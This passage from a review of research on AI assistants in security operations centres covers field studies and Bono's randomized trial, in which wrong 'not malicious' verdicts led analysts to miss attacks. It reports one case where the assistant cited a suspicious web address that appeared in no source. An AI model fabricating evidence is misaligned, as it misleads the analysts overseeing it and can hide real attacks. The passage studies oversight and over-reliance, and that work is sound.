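| Assistant first (4 tickets) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes |

The second attempt benefited from what the researchers had learned in the first. First attempts alone took 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the assistant, which is 37% less time. Comparing only first attempts is fairer, but it uses different tickets for each method and only four tickets per method.

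On one ticket, the assistant wrongly reported an attack on a web server's database, based on the name of the detection rule and the poor reputation of the sender's address. The analyst then told it to examine the traffic, which the report had not used. The assistant found that the request was for a picture with "Reverse" in its file name, which had probably set off the rule, and changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

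The group then gave a later version of the assistant to other analysts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on six of them, who used it on 108 real tickets they chose themselves. They reused at least part of the draft text in 91% of their final reports but kept the assistant's verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%, so they sometimes reused the text without accepting the decision.

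The analysts hardly used the assistant at first. They were unwilling to accept its written account of a look-up, even when it was correct, and one insisted on repeating the look-ups by hand. The researchers then had an ordinary program attach a screenshot of each source page. Use rose, and in the last four weeks of the study the assistant handled 48% of the SOC's tickets, though later changes to the prompt may also have contributed. The model can't fabricate the screenshot, so an analyst can use it to confirm the fact quickly, but not the conclusion the model draws from that fact.

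The three most active analysts appeared to save 30% to 50% of their time. This estimate is rough because it compares recorded times with the analysts' own guesses about how long the work takes by hand.

These studies provide the following evidence on the three possible benefits:

| Study | Preference or use | Speed | Catching the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Blind comparisons of summaries | Timed, with no clear difference | Analysts reported their corrections, but nobody counted missed errors |
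| Nath and colleagues | Opinions in posts | Claims in posts | Anecdotes |
| Banstola and colleagues, 8 tickets | None | Timed by the tool's builders | One example |
| Banstola and colleagues, 108 tickets | Reuse of text, verdicts and recommendations | Recorded times against analysts' guesses | Examples, with no independent check of verdicts |

### When the verdict is wrong

The published counts for the 108 tickets imply that analysts made the assistant's verdict less serious on 34, for instance by changing "uncertain" to "benign", and more serious on only two. They kept all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody investigated the tickets again, and without that independent check a missed attack would look like a correct dismissal.

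Many of the changes drew on knowledge that the assistant lacked. For example, 15 of the 26 verdicts that analysts changed from uncertain to benign came from one rule about a type of network tunnel that students at the university commonly set up. Analysts could also miss fabricated evidence. The assistant once listed a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from. Analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

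Microsoft has run a controlled test with verdicts known to be wrong. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and had each analyst judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious:

- The control group saw the emails in random order, without any help from AI.
- The informed group saw the agent's verdicts and could open its written reasons. The emails it called malicious came first.
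- The third group saw the emails in the same order as the informed group, but without the verdicts or reasons.

Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue. One labelled an attack "not malicious", with a plausible reason, and the other labelled a harmless email "malicious". The informed group knew that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were correct.

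| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers, informed group | Wrong answers, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
| Attack | Not malicious (wrong) | 46% | 17% |

Only the second and fourth differences are statistically significant. The informed analysts did not automatically accept "malicious" verdicts, but they missed nearly three times as many attacks after a wrong "not malicious" verdict.

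Analysts may still have been sensible to give these verdicts some weight. Each queue had 19 harmless emails that the agent correctly cleared, and the informed group raised about four fewer false alarms per analyst on them (19 × 0.21). But they were also 29 percentage points more likely to miss the one attack that the agent had wrongly cleared. On these figures, the verdicts do more harm than good if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm.

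The order of the emails may explain part of the effect. The attack that the agent wrongly cleared came after all the emails it had flagged, and by then analysts may have become less suspicious. The third group's error rates could have tested this, but Bono published error rates only for the other two groups.

Across the full queue, the informed analysts were not significantly faster per email than the control group. But Bono estimates that analysts would find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group if they reviewed only the emails that the agent had flagged. About 83% of that gain would come from skipping the other emails, and 17% from the verdicts and reasons.

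The trial can't show whether the written reason made analysts more likely to accept a wrong verdict, because the informed group had access to both the verdict and the reason. There appears to be no controlled evidence on this question in SOC work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that experiments on how trust signals affect analysts' decisions are scarce. To test this, Bono's design would need another group that sees the verdicts without the reasons. Any difference between that group and the informed group on the wrong verdicts would be the effect of the explanation.

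Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, comes closest. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, with four styles of explanation. Participants were right 65% of the time with a confidence display, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with a statement of what would change the verdict, and 82% with the confidence display and an optional written reason. They read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. But every alert came with some explanation, and Rajhans did not report results separately for wrong verdicts, so the study doesn't show whether giving analysts an explanation is safer than giving them none.

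Research outside security suggests that the effect of explanations depends on how easily people can check the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that over-reliance on automated advice varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Reasons for dismissing an alert could be especially risky because they can be hard to check. An analyst can check a claim that an email links to a fake login page by looking at the link, but may have to repeat the investigation to check a claim that nothing suspicious exists.

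Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it considers harmless, because analysts who see its verdict tend to agree with it anyway. But the control group, which saw no verdict, caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. So when a SOC has analysts review a sample of the agent's dismissals, it could hide the verdict and the reason at first. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.
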